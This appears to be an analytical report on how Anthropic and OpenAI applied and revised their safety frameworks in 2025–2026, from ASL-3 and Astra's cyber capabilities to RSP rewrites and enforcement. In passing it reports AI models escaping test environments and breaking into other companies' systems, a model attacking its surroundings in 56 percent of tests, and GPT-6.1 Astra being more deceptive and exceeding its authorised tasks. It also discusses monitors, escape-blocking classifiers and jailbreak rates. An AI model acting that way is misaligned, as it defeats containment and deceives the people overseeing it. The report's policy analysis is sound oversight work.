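Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy set a threshold for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model but could not rule it out in Opus 4. Its 2024 standard required ASL-3 in that case, even though Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had the capability.

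Some of the evidence came from the controlled trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. A good plan is still far from a working weapon, so the trial didn't show that the model had crossed the threshold. But the result made it hard for Anthropic to argue that the model was safely below it.

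The policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company added classifiers that screen conversations as they happen and block help with these weapons, and tightened security around the model's weights. Both measures were ready by the release date, so the company did not pause and never had to decide when to resume. It called the step precautionary and kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if further testing showed the model did not need them.

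This is roughly how supporters of if-then commitments hoped a deadline would work. Anthropic saw the threshold coming, did the safeguard work, and didn't need to stop. However, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before having to meet it. Blocking help with nerve agents also cost Anthropic fairly little, since few paying customers want it. We learn little from this episode about what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been late.

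### Astra, August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when the first worrying test results for Astra came in.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments but giving no scores. It then paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection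 of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The table lists these stoppages in order, with later dates from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

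| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | Right after the July incident | Gradually, as OpenAI cleared each kind of work |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | By about 4 August | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | 7 August | As each piece of work met them |
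| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | OpenAI gave no date | Still on hold on 1 September |

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, and Astra work that met the new requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that other research and work on customer products also continued. Still, according to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model runs it covered.

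The two-week pause in training was a response to an accident. OpenAI later wrote that it followed the Hugging Face incident, and the dates don't fit a response to Astra. If the pause was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, it must have begun by 4 August, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The threshold did set off the narrower pause announced on 7 August, and the hold on the largest run probably had both causes.

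On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

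In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, with a *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified safeguards to match, but it never halted the development of Astra as a whole. It can defend this on the framework's wording, which applies the halt to a model that reaches Critical. From 7 August to 1 September, OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached that level. When it concluded that Astra had, it announced at the same time that the safeguards were sufficient. The halt therefore never applied, and Astra was by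 then nearly ready for release.

I don't find that defence very convincing, because any company could avoid a halt by delaying the finding until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on it either. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. It is fairer to read the promise as allowing work to continue wherever adequate safeguards are already in place, which is roughly what OpenAI did, though the promise it had written down was broader.

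OpenAI also lacked a Critical standard. By September, it had said that its safeguards must prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain a model that acts without authorisation, but it had not set a pass mark for either requirement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it.

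OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI had said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would help test Astra's capabilities, but it did not give them a veto. In the worked example from its 2023 framework, by contrast, OpenAI would resume training only after outside auditors had confirmed that the risk was lower, provided it could find qualified auditors.

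The evidence OpenAI published was encouraging but incomplete. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At that rate, someone making five independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals about 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.915⁵), though OpenAI also had classifiers and account monitoring in place. The company also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it rather than solve a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's testers were still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when the company announced its verdict.

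Some critics thought OpenAI had acted late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, pointed out that its test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks, and that a more dangerous model would depend on the same kind of containment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected to how the company made the decision. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that AI companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than just ad hoc decisions to slow down, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

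Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies taking as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort but expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

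I think Adler's complaint is the hardest to answer. OpenAI told the public about the two-week pause only after it ended, and nobody could have predicted its length from the framework.

### Anthropic's stoppages in 2026

Anthropic stopped some of its own work that year, mostly because of accidents or faulty training tasks. In July and August, it emerged that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed with a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape, while some environments still awaited human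 review.

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, it revealed a pause that was probably under way when it made that statement. The statement and the pause are compatible, because Anthropic had stopped training in certain environments, not the development of a model, but a reader of the first announcement would not have guessed that any training had stopped.

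An earlier stoppage looks more like a trial protocol. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them for errors and ways to cheat. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and readmitted them only once they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back. Anthropic didn't publish the criteria, but safety frameworks seldom require so plainly that people meet fixed criteria before work resumes.

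That month, Anthropic also decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September that the company had chosen not to release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

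OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It withheld the model but kept developing the series, and in November it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead of clearing the original for release.

The model's behavior triggered this decision, whereas capability thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's framework could still have required the decision. On 1 September, the company had written that models with Astra's cybersecurity abilities need a very high standard of alignment, so a model that fails its alignment tests arguably lacks sufficient safeguards and cannot be sold under the framework. But OpenAI did not publish the level of alignment it required.

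This may still be OpenAI's most convincing decision of 2026, since the company gave up a product it had scheduled for the following month. It also shows the risk of relying on earlier results, because OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and the next version failed.

### Anthropic's two delays, November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports confused two of them, one to training and one to release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly reported a delay in training but also presented it as a pause in release. Amodei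 himself distinguished the two delays, in words that Johnson quotes at some length.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" because its classifiers against misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches and lasts until the classifiers improve, but he gave no date. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

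Anthropic postponed the start of a model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that the company had acted "proactively". The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

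The release pause has a fairly definite condition but no date. The training delay has a date, but its condition is vague. No published test determines when Anthropic may go ahead with either the release or the training.

Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. But a company can still make its existing models more capable through the later stages of training while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic may have slowed those stages somewhat too, because it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

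A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the original schedule. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. That is some reassurance, but it would be better not to depend on a whistleblower.

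Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day, so investors did not seem to regard the delays as a serious loss, though one day's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made the more basic objection that Anthropic's idea of best practice is "still woefully inadequate" and that by racing to set the example it encourages others to race.

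Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This resembles the wait after the first volunteer receives a dose in a phase I trial, and it will be useful only if Anthropic's testers examine the new model during those 14 days.

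Amodei's reasons for delaying training do not include a capability threshold, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. He does make one broad promise in the essay. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment in form, but the trigger is a change of mind at Anthropic.

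### Which of these did a written rule require?

| Decision | What prompted it | What stopped | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out its weapons threshold | Nothing | Required |
| Astra, 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Astra work below the new security requirements | Required, on the fairer reading of the framework |
| Two-week pause at OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Chosen |
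| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | Probably both the incident and Astra | One reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Probably chosen, though the framework could have required it |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The company's view of its own safeguards | General release of new models; the start of pretraining for the next one | Chosen |

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a developer applying such a rule. Anthropic had written down both the trigger and the response, and the rule did not require a pause. With Astra, OpenAI did less than the rule required. Management decided on most of the larger stoppages, usually after an accident or a disappointing test, and no written promise required them.

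These choices can still be good ones. The sponsor of a drug trial may also stop early for reasons that are not in the protocol, and patients are better off if it does. But a stopping rule is meant for cases where the sponsor would rather continue, and it is hard to find such a case here. The best candidate is the pause of 7 August, when OpenAI restricted work on an important release it was preparing. Even then, the company was dealing with the Hugging Face incident, and around the same time more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development. OpenAI might well have slowed down that month even without a framework.

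## Can a developer rewrite the rule once it starts to bind?

A developer that does not want to stop can change its promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its framework once and then announced another rewrite. Some revision was inevitable, since nobody in 2023 could have written a policy fit for the models of 2026. But several revisions loosened a term shortly before the company would have had to act on it.

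### Exceptions for rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy had one narrow exception, under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the exception in a footnote.

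Version 2.0 broadened the exception a year later. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The exception now covered ordinary competitors, whereas the earlier version had required a bad actor and an imminent catastrophe.

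OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Outsiders can at least see whether a rival has released a model, whereas Anthropic could rely on its own forecast of what a rival was about to do.

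Medicine has no equivalent of the competitor clause. A sponsor can't accept more toxicity in its own drug trial just because another company runs a more careless one. The comparison is a little unfair, since an experimental drug endangers only the people who take it, while a careless AI developer may endanger everyone, including its rivals' customers. Still, a competitor clause makes a promise much harder to check, because the developer decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are equivalent, often without knowing much about them.

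### Loosening what was hard to meet

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it also published its lapses under the first version, such as a late round of tests and a missing safety buffer. The new version relaxed most of the rules involved, including the testing interval and the size of the buffer. The testers had also replaced the tasks listed in the first policy, arguably without the amendment this required, and the new policy no longer fixed the tests in advance.

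Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and a company trying to evade its commitments would probably not have disclosed them voluntarily. Anthropic said it had learned that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Each change is defensible by itself, but together they set an awkward precedent, because a missed requirement led to an easier one.

The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasons in the changelog that the biological and chemical danger comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that a jailbreak that works on every topic is more likely to give them that access than theft by one of the few employees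 capable of stealing the model.

That argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the stricter standard. Anthropic cited no new finding about insiders or the model, and the obvious change since then was that it would soon have to meet the standard.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that sentence. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

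| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing the model |
| Help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
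| Opportunities for serious sabotage by the model itself | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, AI analysis of all critical development logs, systematic alignment tests, better jailbreak testing, reports with outside review | A strong argument that no user or insider, even the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

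Anthropic mostly promises to do work, whereas the industry recommendations describe results. Anthropic can therefore complete every item in the middle column and still have a model for which nobody can make the strong argument in the right-hand column, and nothing in the plan would then require it to stop.

Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, along with the references to cyber operations, but it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund point out that it gave no reason for these removals. Cyber had never been a formal threshold, only an ability the company was actively assessing. The timing was still unlucky, because within two months Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and its policy had no threshold for the abilities that mattered most in that decision.

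It would be wrong to say that version 3.0 contains no promise to delay. In an appendix, Anthropic undertakes to hold up development and release in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those at the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that the risk is contained, and must delay until it does or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
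- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.

That leaves out the case people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not commit to delaying anything for it.

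In exchange, Anthropic must now explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on that comparison with rivals, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Outside review is required only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version of the report that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

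The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments", and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. That goal was demanding and had a fairly clear test, but others were much easier. By April, Anthropic had completed a goal of launching some security research projects, which did not require the projects to succeed. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

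### Was it right to withdraw the pledge?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, including its ambiguous thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest safety levels alone, citing a RAND report in which the strictest level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it preferred to change the policy openly.

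Anthropic's central argument for the rewrite was that a developer pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, though it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it. The pledge may then leave the public with a more optimistic view of the risk than it would have had without one.

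The incentive is real, but drug companies have it too, since a company that has invested heavily in a trial would rather not find that its drug has crossed a safety boundary. Drug trials kept those boundaries, and many large trials gave the interim results to a committee outside the company. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports letting someone else declare the threshold crossed at least as well as it supports removing the consequences. In February, Anthropic could reply that no well-established organisation did this kind of review. That reply was weaker by the autumn, when METR was assessing Anthropic's research with access to unpublished data.

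People who had relied on the pledge were angry. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic staff had described the policy to him as binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions, but he preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach. He considers flexibility the basic design principle of the new version.

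The dispute is partly about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky, as quoted by Williams and Freund, called the biggest change a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. "Implied" is a weak word here, because the policy's opening described it as a public commitment, and its terms required Anthropic to pause training if security was not ready. The competitor clause made all of this conditional, but it was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the many people who thought the pledge was binding.

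Williams and Freund were rather negative at first. They feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a release without adequate safeguards would no longer break a well-known promise. They also thought a real pause would have conveyed something to the world that a report never could. They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the pledge and invoke the competitor clause, but would then be tempted to argue that its models added little to the total risk. Or it could withdraw the pledge, explain why and offer something else. Williams and Freund thought the last option was best, partly because they had never considered a pause very likely.

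They also valued what Anthropic offered in return, including its promise to match competitors' safeguards and especially its reports on models it uses only internally. But they thought Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models, without giving up much. They said that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation, and they worried that other companies might copy the withdrawal but not the reports.

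Their comparison seems right if Anthropic would not have kept the pledge anyway. Outsiders could not know that in February 2026, and Anthropic removed the chance to find out by withdrawing the pledge before any model had tested it.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic made four smaller revisions in the next five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This adds little commitment, because a company can always pause its own work. Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports.

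In version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited highly sensitive material and its growth as a company. Under version 3.0, the wide readership had been a safeguard, since employees could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic must now also disclose, in general terms, when it has removed something.

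The more important changes were to the threshold for AI research, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024 and had altered four times by July 2026. In version 2.1, Anthropic split it into a lower threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold in version 3.0.

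Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and showing how it had mitigated them. It was already doing much of that work, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its judgment. Still, Anthropic removed an obligation when it could barely show that the obligation did not apply.

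The remaining threshold was AI that compressed two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and called the change mostly a clarification. The two readings are quite far apart. Suppose that doubling researchers' productivity doubles the pace of work on algorithms and on improvements after training, but leaves the supply of chips alone. With the factors from Anthropic's 2024 estimate (4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for later improvements), a year's progress is then

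4.2 × 2.8² × 3² ≈ 296

which is about 1.6 years of progress at the old rate of 35-fold a year (log 296 / log 35). On these assumptions, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also excluded the case where AI tools double the pace of research while something else, such as a chip shortage, halves it. Progress is then no faster than before, although it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. The exclusion makes sense given that aim, but it also means the threshold applies in fewer cases.

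Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed models dated 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. It put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

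On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The current definition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and the company based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

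This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives, because Anthropic declared a threshold met, based on a forecast, once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to tell investors about such things.

The declaration also shows how much Anthropic gave up in February. Version 2.2 barred it from training or deploying a model past the higher research threshold without safeguards that it had yet to define. Perhaps no model has crossed that threshold yet, since it concerned what a model could do and the new declaration is partly a forecast. But under the old rule the company would have been preparing for a possible halt, whereas under version 3.4 it has a list of security and monitoring work to do. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

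### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had replaced the framework 16 months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI believes the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

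OpenAI had good reason to revise its framework, because its model had escaped during internal testing, long before any release. Nobody was monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now wanted a framework that covered monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as deployment, and it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These changes would make the rules stricter. But OpenAI published no draft, and did not say whether it would keep its promise to halt development at Critical, a promise that Astra was about to test.

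OpenAI then applied the existing framework to Astra, which it classified as Critical on 1 September. By early December it had apparently still not published a new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release, but it doesn't replace the framework. OpenAI is therefore working under a rule that it has publicly called out of date, which may make people inside the company less willing to enforce it.

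### A test for revisions

Clinical trials offer a way to tell an honest revision from an evasive one, because regulators there have long had to judge amendments made halfway through. Four questions matter most:

- **When did the developer make the change?** A revision made when no model is near the threshold is much less suspicious than one made the week before a launch.
- **What did it know?** A developer that has seen a new model's test scores can tailor the rule to them, like a trial sponsor that has seen unblinded results.
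- **Who approved it?** In a trial, a regulator or an ethics board outside the company usually has to agree.
- **Which rule did it apply to the case at hand?** If the developer finishes the current case under the old rule, it gains little from the timing.

The questions apply only to revisions that loosen a rule. A developer should be free to tighten its policy at once, just as a trial sponsor is free to remove an immediate hazard.

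Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have refused a revision. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI controls its own framework. The revisions differ more on the other questions than on who approves them.

| Revision | What the company knew | Rule applied to the case at hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | It had missed some requirements; no model had reached the weapons threshold | None at stake | Mostly passes |
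| OpenAI, April 2025 | No model had reached Critical | None at stake at Critical | Passes on timing |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Opus 4 was about to need ASL-3 | New | Fails, over a small change |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | The lower research threshold was becoming hard to rule out | Old for Opus 4.6, new for later models | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Readers had understood the research threshold in two ways | New | Mixed |
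| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Research was accelerating, perhaps by nearly a factor of 2 | New | Fails on timing |
| OpenAI's rewrite, announced August 2026 | Astra might be Critical | Old | Passes so far |

Version 3.2 is left out because it tightened the policy. Anthropic's only explanation for the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 was that it better matched the danger the company had in mind, which is too little information to judge the threshold.

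The failure of version 3.4 probably made no difference to the August assessment. The revision excluded the case of steady progress, which did not apply to Anthropic because its progress was speeding up. A clinical trial regulator would still object, because a sponsor should not redefine an endpoint a week before the data cut-off.

Version 3.0 does better on this test than version 2.2, even though Anthropic gave up far more in it. The company announced the change prominently, explained it at length and first judged Opus 4.6 under the old policy. It also said it wanted to act before its models reached the higher levels, which is the right time to amend a rule. Because the test covers only how a developer changes a promise, a developer can do well on it while withdrawing a good promise.

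Anthropic has to publish a revision no later than the day it takes effect, so it can announce a looser rule and use it on the same day. Requiring three months' notice before looser terms take effect would be a simple fix for much of this timing problem. Under that requirement, Opus 4 would have had to meet the stricter security standard, and Anthropic would have judged its July 2026 models by the April definition of the research threshold. The delay would barely affect a developer when no model is close to a threshold.

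## Who can make a developer keep the commitment?

A commitment can be enforced only if someone notices when the developer breaks it and someone has the power to respond. The developer's own employees are the most likely to notice, but they usually have the least power to respond.

### Inside the company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's policy. Staff can report suspected violations through an anonymous channel, according to Williams and Freund, and a third party reviews once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could catch a late report but is less likely to catch a bad judgment about a model, because the company can follow every step of a procedure and still reach the wrong answer. The board can also change an inconvenient policy before anyone breaches it.

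The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. It has a say in choosing directors, so it could eventually replace a board that ignored the policy, but that is slow if a training run should stop this week. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

On paper, OpenAI has a stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The memorandum explicitly covers releases, but the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing.

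### Reputation and scorecards

Outsiders with no legal powers can compare what companies promised with what they disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence, using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

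A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score as badly as one with none. The eight commitments covered matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. None was a promise to stop, so the results don't show whether companies would keep such a promise.

Stelling and colleagues list 18 signatories of the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Six of them had still not done so that December. The signatories also made a broader promise to keep risks below their own limits, but nobody can properly assess whether they have kept it, because most never set a measurable limit.

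The only penalty in either case was bad publicity, which was mild for a company that few people associate with safety. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge even though it probably had more to lose.

### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators can see much more than someone scoring public documents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early trial of embedded evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

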